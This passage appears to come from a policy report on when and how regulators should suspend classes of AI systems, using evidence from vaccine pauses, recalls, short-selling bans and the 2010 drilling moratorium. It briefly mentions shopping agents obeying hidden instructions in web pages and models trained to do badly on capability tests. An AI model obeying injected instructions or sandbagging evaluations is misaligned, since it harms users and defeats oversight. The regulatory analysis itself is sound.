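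Vaccination may have been about to slow down even without the Johnson & Johnson pause. The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* (2021) used interviews with some of the same people before and after the pause, and concluded that major damage to attitudes was very unlikely. Its follow-up, *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause*, suggested that most of the people who were keen to have a vaccine had already had one. A model that doesn't fully account for this would attribute to the pause a slowdown that had a different cause.

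Other surveys mostly had similar results, with some exceptions. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) surveyed about 56,000 unvaccinated people. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. But among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy had been falling before the pause and began to rise during it. Using Census Bureau data, *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) found no change in the overall trend, but people who were already hesitant worried more about safety. The data ended three days after the pause, too early to show a lasting effect.

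One small survey suggests that fear spread to other brands. In *COVID-19 vaccination preferences during a pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine administration* (2023), 61% of unvaccinated people who had heard about the clots wanted no vaccine at all, compared with 41% of those who had not. But people who already distrust vaccines may pay more attention to news about side effects, so the news may not have changed anyone's mind.

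Some European countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 and others did not, so the others can serve as a comparison group. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused with nine that carried on. First-dose uptake was about 0.5% lower in the countries that paused, which could easily be due to chance. But people in the other nine countries had read the same news, which could have hidden an effect. The study also left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed, so it covers only short pauses.

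The two pauses probably did little harm to vaccination in general, and the American one did lasting harm to the reputation of one product, the single-dose Johnson & Johnson vaccine. But people who were hard to reach twice, such as the homeless and the housebound, had few alternatives and probably found it harder than others to switch to a two-dose vaccine. Most state and local vaccination programmes had focused their efforts with the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on these people, though hospitals, clinics and schools also gave it.

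### Halts that miss their aim

In a short sale, an investor borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, most of the world's regulators banned or restricted short selling, largely because they feared it was driving down bank share prices. These bans were in effect moratoriums on a practice, and they varied by country in when they began and ended, which stocks they covered and how strict they were. This gave researchers many differences to compare.

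In *Short-Selling Bans Around the World*, Beber and Pagano used these differences and also matched stocks under a ban with similar stocks that were not. They found that the bans did not support share prices, except possibly those of American financial companies. The bans also made shares harder to trade, especially those of small companies, and made prices slower to reflect new information.

The American exception shows why it helps to have data from many countries. The main US ban ran from September 19 to October 8, 2008 and applied to financial stocks. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, whose work is described in a VoxEU column on the bans, compared those stocks with others on the same market and found that trading conditions worsened for the banned stocks. The same method cannot settle how the ban affected prices, because the US Treasury announced its plan to rescue the banks on the day the ban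 began, and the rescue helped the same companies. A coincidence of this kind is less likely to explain why the bans failed in so many other countries.

Even with perfect compliance, the short-selling ban would have failed if short sellers were not the main reason prices were falling. Because regulators had a clear aim, economists could at least find out that the ban had missed it. An AI suspension order might easily aim only to "reduce risk", and it could then fail in the same way without anyone noticing.

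### Which findings apply to AI

Unlike a carmaker, the developer of a hosted model can repair it for every user at once, without having to reach owners through letters or advertising. This shortens the period in which a suspension can prevent harm. If the repair takes four days, the regulator should count only the harm that the class would have done in those four days, not in a full year. Open-weight models are a harder case than cars because nobody has a list of who downloaded them, whereas a car regulator can write to registered owners.

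Substitution will be much faster with AI than it was with electricity. Japanese households took a month or two to react to a higher price, whereas someone who loses access to one AI model can open another within minutes. Companies that route requests between models can switch without their customers doing anything. Harm from substitution can therefore begin on the first day. This is especially likely if rival products have the same fault, as Anthropic's tests suggested for Fable 5. A moratorium removes the rivals too, but it may push users towards downloaded models with weaker safeguards.

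AI harm also often falls on people who are not users, so the vaccine studies are a poor guide to behaviour. People who took the Johnson & Johnson vaccine bore the risk themselves, and many chose to avoid it without any order. A person who uses an image generator to make fake nude images of a colleague bears none of the harm and has no reason to look for a safer tool. The users who do the most damage may well be the first to find a replacement. Suppose 5% of users cause 80% of the harm. If all of them switch to an equally harmful tool and everyone else stops, use falls by 95% but harm falls by only 20%. A regulator who measured only use would greatly overestimate how much harm the suspension had prevented. Germany is a closer parallel, because the air pollution harmed people whether or not they had used the electricity.

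A loss of trust matters less for most AI products than it did for vaccines, where it could leave people unprotected against a disease. Someone who stops trusting a shopping agent can do their own shopping. The exceptions are systems that protect people. Anthropic's partners used Mythos 5 to defend computer networks, so during the two weeks they went without it, flaws it would have helped them find may have stayed open to attackers. For a system like that, the designer of a ban should treat substitution harm as seriously as the fault itself.

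### What to measure before and during a halt

A designer can collect most of the useful information before the halt begins, some of it within a day:

- How often the class causes harm per task, and how many tasks it carries out.
- Who suffers the harm and which users cause it. If a small group causes most of it, a restriction on that group may prevent nearly as much harm as a full halt.
- How the likely substitutes behave. Engineers can send the requests that caused the incident to the five or six products that users are most likely to choose next.
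- Who has no substitute. A phone survey of hospitals or emergency services would be a start, and the US vaccine agencies ran one with vaccination programmes during their ten-day pause.
- What result would count as success, as a number with a date. For example, the aim might be to halve the number of thefts by shopping agents within three weeks, across all agents and not only the suspended ones.

A comparison group also needs planning. The Grok blocks could almost have served as an experiment, since Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines imposed and lifted them on different days. Researchers could have compared daily reports of new fake images in those countries with reports from neighbouring countries that did not block Grok. But X tightened its own rules during the same weeks, which makes the effect of the blocks hard to isolate, as with the American bank rescue. Fable 5 offers even less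 basis for comparison because it went offline everywhere at once.

A regulator could create a comparison group by lifting the suspension in some regions before others, in random order. If harm rises first in the regions that get the systems back first, the systems are the likely cause. Staggering the start of the suspension would also create a comparison group, but it is harder to justify because it would leave people in the later regions exposed in the meantime.

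During the suspension, the regulator should count incidents involving substitutes as well as the suspended systems, and monitor traffic to rival products and to services that host open-weight models. Traffic data will miss some evasion, as when some Italians reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks, so the regulator will also have to survey users to find part of what is hidden. Because victims are often not users, reports from hospitals, abuse hotlines and security firms may be more useful than complaints to the developer. The regulator should also ask these sources about harm caused by losing access to the suspended systems, because nobody will report it as an AI incident.

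For rare harms, even a perfect count of incidents can't show whether a short halt worked. If investigators would expect three incidents in that period without a halt, the probability of seeing none even if the halt has no effect is e^(−3), or about 5%. If they would expect only one, the probability is 37%, so an incident-free halt is weak evidence that it worked. The regulator can then track more frequent warning signs, such as how often agents obey hidden instructions in cases where no money is lost. If those signs become as common among the substitutes as they were in the suspended class, the halt has only moved the danger to the substitutes, and the regulator should widen the halt or end it.

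## Estimating what a suspension will cost

A suspension has four kinds of cost:

- lost use, meaning what users can no longer do, allowing for what they can still do with substitutes;
- the losses of the company whose system failed;
- the losses of innocent companies, which had no incident but belong to the same class;
- delayed investment, meaning products and research that companies put off because they fear a long suspension or another one.

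The costs that different parties report from a suspension overlap, so a regulator who adds them up will get too high a total. In an invented example, a customer pays $100 a month for a coding agent that saves $400 worth of work, and the developer spends $60 a month running it. A month-long suspension leaves the customer $300 worse off and the developer $40 worse off, a total of $340. Adding the $400 of lost work to the $100 of lost revenue would give $500.

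Suppose the customer can switch to a rival agent that has the same price and running cost but saves only $350 of work. The customer loses $50. The developer still loses $40, but the rival gains $40, so the total cost is $50. A moratorium would remove the rival too and raise the total cost back to $340. The cost of suspending one company's agent is therefore a poor guide to the cost of suspending a whole class.

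### The company whose product failed

Boeing's losses from the 737 MAX grounding show how much a suspension can cost. In January 2020, ten months after the aircraft stopped flying, Boeing estimated the total at more than $18 billion. About $8 billion was compensation for airlines, a little over $6 billion was the extra cost of building the aircraft more slowly, and $4 billion was the expected cost of stopping and restarting production. The US grounding lasted another ten months.

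An estimate of what the grounding cost society should leave out some of this. The compensation covered losses that the airlines had suffered, so including both would count the same losses twice. Even if regulators had let the aircraft fly, Boeing would have had to repair the software and would probably have lost some orders. The developer of a hosted model has no unsold stock to store. It may have to keep paying for computing power that it rents on long contracts, but it can use the idle machines to train or test other models.

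Boeing is an extreme case. Economists have studied share prices around recalls to find the usual effect of a safety problem on a company. They estimate how the shares would have moved with the rest of the market and attribute any difference to the recall. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) found that, in car recalls between 1975 and 1981, a company lost about 2.5% of its value in the eleven days around a recall. *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988) found that the loss in major car recalls was nearly seven times the direct cost of the recall. If that is right, most of the damage comes from something other than the repair, such as a worse reputation or the threat of lawsuits.

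The finding weakened when the data were re-examined. Carmakers often announced one recall soon after another, which makes it hard to tell which announcement moved the share price. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, corrected some classifications and kept only the recalls that did not overlap with others, which left 29 of the original 63. The average loss fell to 0.31%, which could easily be due to chance, and only one recall had a clear effect on its own. With so few recalls, though, they could have missed a modest loss.

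Marcus and Bromiley found a fall in share prices like Jarrell and Peltzman's in the two days around a recall, but it had almost disappeared after ten days. Most of it came from Chrysler, which was at risk of bankruptcy, and from two short periods in the 1970s. An undergraduate thesis by Stephan (2018), *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, covers 201 large recalls from 1980 to 2016, leaves out Chrysler and finds an average effect of about zero. By contrast, *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers 1,460 American recalls of many kinds of product from 1990 to 2014, reports clear losses on announcement days.

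An ordinary recall probably does little lasting damage to a large, healthy carmaker like Toyota, but it can do much more to a weak one like Chrysler. A young AI company with one product is closer to Chrysler's position. These studies are some guide to reputational damage but very little guide to lost sales, because a recalled car model usually stays on sale, whereas a suspension cuts off a product's revenue. A regulator can estimate the lost sales from the company's accounts, and should also ask how many weeks the company could survive without that revenue.

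### Innocent companies

Whether competitors gain or lose depends largely on how widespread buyers think the fault is. Buyers switch to another company if they think only one company has the fault, but they may buy less from everyone if they think the whole industry has it.

The American toy recalls of 2007 are the best-studied example of the second reaction. That year the consumer-safety regulator issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. Most of the toy recalls involved lead, and Chinese factories had made almost all of the toys. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009) found in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* that manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25% fewer infant and preschool toys at Christmas 2007 than two years earlier.

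Freedman and colleagues could not prove that the recalls caused the whole fall in toy sales, because every toy company faced the same news, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. But book sales were flat and video game sales rose sharply, so a weak economy does not fully explain the fall. In a poll that October, a third of adults said they would buy fewer toys because of the recalls. Households also seem to have switched to more expensive toys, so revenue fell less than unit sales.

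The companies at fault did not always suffer most. Mattel had 12 recalls, but its Christmas sales of these toys, adjusted for sales earlier in the year, fell by 18%, while the whole market fell by 25%. Several companies with no recalls lost more than the market did. Parents who avoided one kind of toy could buy another from Mattel, perhaps without noticing who made it, but a specialist had nothing else to sell them. Specialists also lost some sales because buyers confused their toys with recalled ones. After RC2 recalled its Thomas the Tank Engine trains, sales of Thomas vehicles made by other companies fell by 43%.

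Evidence from other industries is mixed on how a recall affects competitors. Jarrell and Peltzman found that rival carmakers also lost value, but Hoffer and colleagues found no significant effect on them. In the study of 1,460 recalls, rivals' shares rose briefly.

After a serious AI incident, innocent companies may lose customers even if the regulator does nothing, so the cost of a moratorium is only the additional loss it causes. That loss could be most of their revenue while the halt lasts, but the halt may also save them some sales later. A customer who cannot tell which shopping agents obey hidden instructions may avoid all of them for months, and might come back sooner if each agent had to pass a public test. Toys had no comparable safety measure until after that Christmas, when Congress tightened the limits on lead. The toy results also suggest that a moratorium will be hardest on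 small developers with a single product, even when the fault was in a large company's model.

### Jobs in the Gulf of Mexico

Even the government that orders a halt can badly misjudge its cost. In July 2010, the US Department of the Interior estimated that the halt to deepwater drilling might eliminate about 23,000 jobs. A government report in September lowered the estimate to between 8,000 and 12,000 jobs, with most of the losses temporary.

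In *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2014), the economist Joseph Aldy compared employment and wages in coastal counties with those in counties that neither the spill nor the moratorium had directly affected. Employment and wages rose in Louisiana's coastal parishes, including those most dependent on oil. The clearest job losses were on Florida's Gulf coast south of the Panhandle, where hotels probably lost tourists who feared oil on the beaches.

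Aldy's estimate doesn't show that the moratorium caused no job losses, because it measures the combined effect of the spill, the clean-up and the moratorium. The clean-up employed tens of thousands of people, and without it Louisiana might well have lost jobs. Many drilling companies also kept their crews during the halt because they expected to need them again. A forecast that counts every idle rig as a lost crew will miss both the clean-up hiring and the retained crews. Employment totals also don't show losses that fall on a few companies, such as the two drillers that later went bankrupt.

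A regulator who expects an AI moratorium to idle workers should ask employers what those workers would do during it. Some would go back to doing the task by hand. Manual work may raise employment for a few weeks, but it is still a cost because the same work takes more people.

### Programmers in Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's four-week interruption of ChatGPT in 2023 let economists measure lost use directly. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

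The 50% fall was in one measure, the chance that a programmer released a finished version of some software on a given day. That chance averaged only 2.4%, so the fall was about one percentage point. It appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and their total activity on the site did not change significantly.

A year later the same economists replaced the study with a larger one and reached a different conclusion. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at the four working days before and after the order. They found no significant effect on overall output. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported bugs and other open tasks. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two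 working days after the order, and project owners accepted more of their changes.

To explain why beginners did better without ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that it gave them faulty code and that they could not spot the errors. They cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. ChatGPT may also have distracted the beginners.

*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that users in Italy immediately lost 8.7% of their productivity. Estimates of the effect of a single order range from a fall by half, on one narrow measure, to nothing measurable. A regulator who had relied on the study that found a fall by half would have greatly overestimated the effect.

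All three estimates understate the loss for people who went without AI tools, because some Italians kept using ChatGPT through virtual private networks and GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stayed available. Searches for virtual private networks jumped after the order. The studies mostly cover only a few days, and they provide little evidence about private company code or work other than programming.

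Most importantly, the Italian figures concern a much weaker system. A programmer in 2023 asked a chatbot for help and then did the work. A company that hands whole tasks to an agent has more to lose from a suspension, especially if it no longer employs people who can do those tasks. The figures are early evidence of how to measure lost use, but nobody should apply them to an agent moratorium today.

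The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 is a closer match. Researchers could compare teams that had built on Fable 5 with similar teams that used other companies' models, before and after June 12. Because Opus 4.8 stayed on sale, this would measure the loss from using a somewhat weaker model for a few weeks, which is less than the loss from a moratorium. Companies can also count the tasks that staff left unfinished during ordinary outages. An outage of a few hours may understate the loss from a long halt, because people can postpone work and catch up the next day, but it may also overstate it, because they have no time to arrange a substitute.

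### Share prices and delayed investment

Share prices give a much larger estimate for Italy. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, sorted Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist, and matched them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The Italian companies more exposed to ChatGPT lost about 9% of their value relative to the less exposed ones while it was suspended. Smaller and newer companies lost more.

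The loss is far larger than four weeks of lost use would explain. For example, if a company worth 15 times its annual profit made no profit for a month, its value should fall by 1/(12 × 15), or about 0.6%. Losing a chatbot for a month should reduce its value by much less.

Investors may instead have feared that Italy would go on restricting AI. The shares of exposed companies did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits this explanation but could also mean that something else was wrong with those companies. To test for that, Bertomeu and colleagues looked at August 2022, when a rating agency gave Italy's government debt a negative outlook, and found no similar pattern. This makes general worries about Italy a less likely cause, but it does not rule out every other event in April 2023. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly, so some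 companies may have gained what others lost.

The journal version, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, focuses on financial analysts, and its abstract does not mention the 9%. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who followed the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, which usually means that investors are less sure what a share is worth. These effects are more believable than the 9% as results of losing a tool for a month.

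If fear of future restrictions did cause most of the fall, much of the cost of a suspension depends on what companies expect to happen next. A regulator can reduce that cost by naming the fault and saying what would end the suspension. An order that applies "until further notice", like the one against Fable 5, leaves investors guessing about what would end it.

The cost of delayed investment is also easy to overstate. If a company postpones a $1 billion data centre by three months but still builds it, the loss is about $20 million at an annual return of 8%, not $1 billion. Some delays are useful, because money spent during the investigation might have gone into products with the same fault.

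### The decision rule

With estimates of both harm and cost, a regulator can compare them week by week. The rule is to suspend while

*p* × *h* × *e* > *c* + *s*.

As before, *p* is the chance of a shared fault. If the fault exists, the class would do harm *h* each week, and the order would remove a share *e* of that harm. The order's downsides are the benefit lost each week, *c*, and the weekly substitution harm, *s*.

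To avoid double counting, *e* should account for evasion and for substitutes that have the same fault, while *s* should include only the harm that substitutes cause whether or not they have the fault. *c* should include the four costs, minus whatever one company gains from another's loss.

Suppose *p* is 0.38, as in the earlier example of four incidents in a cluster, *h* is $50 million, *e* is 0.6, *c* is $8 million and *s* is $2 million. These numbers are all illustrative. The expected harm prevented is 0.38 × 50 × 0.6 = $11.4 million a week. The cost is 8 + 2 = $10 million a week, so the regulator should suspend the class.

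The margin is thin, and a modest change in any one estimate can reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Harm prevented per week | Cost per week | Suspend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11.4 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Chance of a shared fault falls to 0.30 | $9 million | $10 million | No |
| Order removes half of the harm | $9.5 million | $10 million | No |
| Lost benefit rises to $10 million | $11.4 million | $12 million | No |
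| Weekly harm doubles to $100 million | $22.8 million | $10 million | Yes |

As the Italian studies show, nobody will know *c* to within 20% in the first week. When the two sides are this close, the regulator cannot decide from the numbers. It can then look for a restriction that removes most of the harm at a much lower cost, or pay for better evidence.

Suspending saves 50 × 0.6 − 10 = $20 million a week if the fault exists and wastes $10 million a week if it does not. A regulator who knew whether the fault existed would suspend only if it did, saving 0.38 × 20 = $7.6 million a week on average, compared with $1.4 million for suspending without knowing. Learning the truth a week sooner is therefore worth about $6.2 million, which would pay for a great deal of testing.

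The regulator should repeat the calculation as evidence arrives and, in this example, lift the suspension once *p* falls below one third. The other numbers will also change. As users learn to cope, *c* falls. But if they cope by evading the order, as some Italians did, *e* falls too, so a lower *c* may mean that the suspension has stopped working.

One-off costs need separate treatment because they do not grow with the length of the suspension. If switching everyone to other tools and back costs $5 million, and the suspension saves a net $1.4 million a week, it would have to run for almost four weeks to recover that cost, and a halt of a few days would lose money. Once users have switched away, the regulator should count only the costs that are still avoidable.

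The rule also adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who bears them. A moratorium can pass the test by a wide margin and still bankrupt a small developer whose system never had the fault. This is a reason to let such developers quickly prove that their systems lack the fault, or to compensate them, but not to keep a dangerous class of systems in use.

### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

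The rule works best for harms that are frequent enough to count, such as thefts by shopping agents. It is less reliable when the worst outcome is a disaster that has never happened. Suppose that the fault, if it exists, could lead to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 each week, *h* is $100 million, and with the other numbers unchanged the regulator should suspend. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, *h* is $10 million and the regulator should not. The regulator has to guess which chance is right, because no record of past incidents can distinguish between them.

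The value of *e* is also less reliable for disasters, because the few people who want to cause one are the most likely to evade the order.

Irreversible harm is a separate problem for the rule. Someone who follows the rule in many ordinary cases will sometimes be wrong, but the savings from the good decisions will cover the losses from the bad ones. A large enough disaster leaves nobody able to make up the loss, whereas a suspension can end as soon as tests find nothing. If those tests will take two weeks, an unnecessary halt in the example wastes at most $20 million, and a regulator might reasonably accept that loss as insurance even when the weekly calculation comes out slightly against a suspension.

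An established economic argument supports treating such cases differently. Marcus and Bromiley write that direct controls on a dangerous activity are justified when courts cannot easily measure the harm, or when the losses are irreversible and no payment could make up for them. Cost still matters in these cases, because they add that limiting the activity must be possible at reasonable expense.

Without such a condition, officials could justify almost anything as caution, since they can imagine a catastrophe for nearly every class of AI systems. Suspensions can also do irreversible harm. Companies close, and people may die without what the regulator switched off, as they probably did in Japan when electricity became more expensive.

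A regulator can guard against both mistakes by setting a limit on the chance of disaster in advance, separately from the weekly calculation. Aircraft designers, for example, must keep the chance of a failure that would destroy the aircraft to no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. AI developers cannot yet estimate such small probabilities, so a limit for AI would have to be cruder and would need some evidence behind it. Before officials rely on the limit, the rules could require them to list each step from the fault to the disaster and say which steps investigators have already seen a system take.

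## Drawing the boundary of the suspended class

A regulator must settle which systems the order would cover before applying the decision rule, because a wider class increases both the harm the order prevents and the losses it causes. Ideally the order would cover every system with the fault and no others. But outsiders usually can't see a fault, so officials have to define the class by a feature that both they and the companies can check. The nationality limit in the Fable 5 order did not meet this requirement.

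### Nine ways to define a class

The table compares nine features that an order could use, with a mixture of real and invented examples.

| Defining feature | Example | Safe systems it includes | Dangerous systems it misses | How a company could get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Everything sold by the firm that had the incident | Its products without the fault | Competitors' products with the fault | Sell through a partner or a new subsidiary |
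| Named model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Versions with strong safeguards | Other models that can do the same things | Release a slightly changed model under a new name |
| Training compute | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large models without the fault | Small models that learned from large ones | Train the next model just below the line |
| Tested capability | Models that can break into a test network | Models whose filters block such requests | Models whose abilities the test failed to bring out | Train the model to do badly on the test |
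| Shared component | Agents that use a particular browsing tool | Agents that use it only on their owner's web pages | Agents with other tools that have the same flaw | Copy the tool and change a few lines |
| Degree of autonomy | Agents that spend money without approval | An agent that reorders printer paper from one supplier | Agents whose users approve everything unread | Add an approval button that nobody reads |
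| Use | Shopping agents | Shopping agents that resist hidden instructions | The same agents when they book travel | Describe the product as a general assistant |
| User group | Products for children under 16 | Children's products with good safeguards | Products for adults that children also use | Market the product to adults |
| Missing safeguard | Agents that don't screen outside text for instructions | Agents that cannot make payments anyway | Agents whose screening doesn't work | Install a token screen |

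The best boundary for a suspended class is one that a product can leave only when its maker repairs the fault. A company that adds effective screening to its agent, even if only to escape the order, has done what the regulator wanted, because the product is no longer dangerous. But if the boundary depends on how a product is labeled, a company could also escape the order by renaming its shopping agent a general assistant without fixing the fault.

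Training compute does badly by this standard, although it has the advantage that nobody can change it for an existing model. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned a California policy group that some models above a compute threshold may pose little risk, while others below it may become dangerous through distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) or through more computation when answering. LawAI therefore wants lawmakers to keep thresholds up to date. The FRONTIER Act would set its threshold at 10^26 operations and let officials raise it but not lower it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Even an increase would take at least 180 days to come into force, which is far too slow for an emergency.

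Drafters can combine features, but each way of combining them has a drawback. "Agents that read outside web pages and can send money" is a narrower class than either feature alone would define, but a company can take its product out of the class by changing either feature. If "or" replaces "and", the company has to change both, but the class includes many more safe products. None of the nine features is right for every incident, and some incidents need two or three.

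### Water depth in the Gulf of Mexico

The 2010 drilling moratorium ran into trouble because the government based its boundary on a different feature from the one its evidence concerned. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Department of the Interior spent 30 days reviewing offshore safety. The draft that outside experts saw proposed a six-month halt to exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. The final report instead recommended stopping work on all 33 wells that floating rigs were then drilling in the Gulf, except BP's relief wells, and issuing no permits for new ones. Three days later, a notice to companies set the boundary at a water depth of 500 feet, a figure that was not in the report. Eight of the experts publicly disagreed with the broader halt.

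In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), Judge Martin Feldman of the federal district court in New Orleans blocked the Interior Department's order suspending drilling in more than 500 feet of water. The depth limit had some basis, since rigs have to float in water that deep, but the department had not explained it. Nor had the department analysed the danger from the 33 rigs or considered a narrower alternative, such as suspending each rig until it met the new safety rules. Its evidence included a test in which shear rams, the blades that should cut the drill pipe and help seal a well in an emergency, failed on three of six rigs. Feldman found it incomprehensible that such tests could support a limit at 500 feet. His objection had merit, because the tests showed a problem with a piece of equipment, not with drilling at a particular depth.

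Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" David Guest, a lawyer quoted in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, answered that if a 747 failed and crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause. Both comparisons make sense, but Guest's class shares a design, while Feldman's has little in common except flight. The department needed to show that deepwater rigs were more like 747s than like airplanes in general.

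In July, the Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010) redefined the suspended class by the wells' blowout preventers instead of water depth. A blowout preventer is a stack of valves and rams that seals a well when oil and gas surge up it. The new order covered wells with a preventer on the seabed, which is hard to reach and repair, and wells with one at the surface on a floating rig or platform, where currents strain the pipe leading down to the seabed. The memorandum described the earlier 500-foot line as a "shorthand proxy" for this equipment.

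The memorandum also gave evidence of a shared fault. The very few companies that made blowout preventers tended to use standard parts, and tests had just found problems with the preventers on the relief wells that BP was drilling to stop the leak. Inspectors had found no violations on 27 of the 29 rigs they visited after the accident, but this did little to reassure Interior Secretary Ken Salazar, because the Deepwater Horizon had also passed its last inspections.

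*Interior hits the pause button again* (2010), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argued that the new order squarely met the court's main objection and ought to survive a challenge. The main change was in the reasons for the order, and the boundary hardly moved. The Interior Department's announcement, *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling*, said that the new order covered most deepwater drilling, as the old one had. A floating rig in 400 feet of water would have escaped the first order and fallen under the second, but such cases were probably rare.

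Better reasons did not persuade Feldman, who described both orders as blanket moratoriums in *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (2011). In its own ruling in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, the appeals court declined to say whether he had been right to block the first order, because the department had already withdrawn it. Feldman's ruling is therefore one judge's preliminary view, and another judge might be more lenient. An AI order that invites the same objection would still be unwise, especially when defining the class by the feature that the evidence concerns has no downside.

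The definition by equipment was also useful when Salazar ended the suspension in October, because the Department of the Interior's *Decision Memorandum* used it to identify the wells that had to meet new conditions. A definition based on depth would have been less useful for this, because operators can repair equipment to meet a condition but cannot change the depth.

Feldman noted that permits for shallow-water drilling had also been delayed, although neither order covered it. AI systems outside a suspended class could face similar delays if one office both suspends existing systems and approves new ones, because its staff may be too busy or too nervous to approve anything that resembles the suspended class.

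### Letting the cause decide

Investigators can look for the feature that should define the suspended class by changing one part of the failed system at a time. In the invented case of the shopping agent that obeyed a criminal's hidden text, engineers could repeat the attack with a different model, then with a different browsing tool, and then with a rule that the user must confirm every payment. Suppose the attack still works with four of five other models and with every browsing tool, but fails when the user must confirm payments. Suspending only the original model would then leave most of the danger in place, and suspending the browsing tool would not stop the attack. If other companies' agents fail in the same way, the regulator should suspend agents that can send money without confirmation.

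Other causes call for other boundaries:

- If the fault is in the trained weights, the order should name the model and the versions made from it.
- If it is in a piece of software that many products use, the order should name the component and describe the flaw, so that a copy with a few changed lines is still covered.
- If the danger is an ability that no available safeguard can contain, the class should be the models that show the ability in a test. The regulator should keep some of the test questions secret.
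- If the harm falls on people who cannot protect themselves, such as young children, a user group makes sense.
- If a company has hidden evidence, officials may have to suspend all its similar products, because they cannot rely on what it tells them about any of them.

This list omits training compute because compute never causes an incident. Like water depth, it is a proxy, and officials should use it only when they have no time to test for the property it stands for.

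### When nobody knows the cause

Salazar did not know why the blowout preventer had failed, since it was still on the seabed. Two of his three reasons for the July order applied whatever the cause. First, the industry had no reliable way to stop a deepwater blowout, and BP had failed to stop this one in more than 80 days. Second, the ships and crews that would have to clean up another spill were already busy with the current one. BP had reported that it could skim about 490,000 barrels of oil a day, but its skimmers were averaging fewer than 900.

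AI regulators could reason in the same way. Before anyone knows why an agent failed, officials could suspend agents that their makers cannot shut down within an hour, or that keep no record of their actions. Such agents may be no more likely to fail than others, but a failure would do more damage. The companies would also know exactly what to fix.

Salazar also made a weaker argument, that not knowing the cause was itself an unacceptable risk. This argument has no natural limit, because if not knowing the cause is enough reason to halt a deepwater well, it seems to be enough reason to halt a shallow one too.

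A more disciplined approach is to list the possible causes and work out which products each one would affect. For example, investigators might be sure that an incident has one of three causes: a fault in a model used by four products (50% likely), a fault in a browsing tool used by 30 products, including those four (30%), or a weakness in all 300 agents on the market (20%). The four products are affected whichever cause is right. The other 26 that use the browsing tool have a 50% chance of being affected, and the remaining 270 have a 20% chance.

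The regulator can apply the decision rule to each group separately. In the earlier example, suspension was worthwhile when the chance of a fault was above one third. If the harm and cost per product are similar across the groups, a provisional order should cover the 30 products and leave the other 270 running. Suppose tests then clear the browsing tool. Ruling out that explanation raises the chance of a general weakness from 20% to about 29%, which is still below one third. The 26 products can return to service, and the other four stay suspended.

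If investigators using this method leave the true cause off their list, the boundary may be wrong, so they should reserve some probability for causes that nobody has thought of.

### Partial orders in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce limit a single order by user, purpose, access channel and missing safeguard. The Secretary could also treat development, deployment and the developer's internal use separately. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, for example, an order could bar a company from running its model internally without strict containment but not restrict its service to customers.

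By default, the order would cover any model made by changing the suspended model's weights, whether through further training, compression or merging with another model. This would prevent a company from making a small change and selling the result under a new name. It would also cover repaired models, so a developer that retrained its model to remove the fault could not sell the new version until the Secretary lifted the order or exempted that version. The Secretary could avoid this delay by stating in the original order which repairs would exempt a version.

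An order under the bill would also cover derived models, meaning any model developed after the developer receives the order and trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. This provision is meant to address distillation, but it leaves large gaps when another company does the distilling.

Suppose the Secretary suspends a model made by Company A because users can trick it into writing serious cyberattacks. Company B, an ordinary customer, has saved two million of the model's answers. If B finished training its own model on them the day before A received the order, the extension does not apply. If B starts training the day after, the extension might apply, but only if the answers count as a substantial part of the training. The bill does not define "substantial", and two million answers could be 1% of B's training data and still supply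 most of its model's hacking skill.

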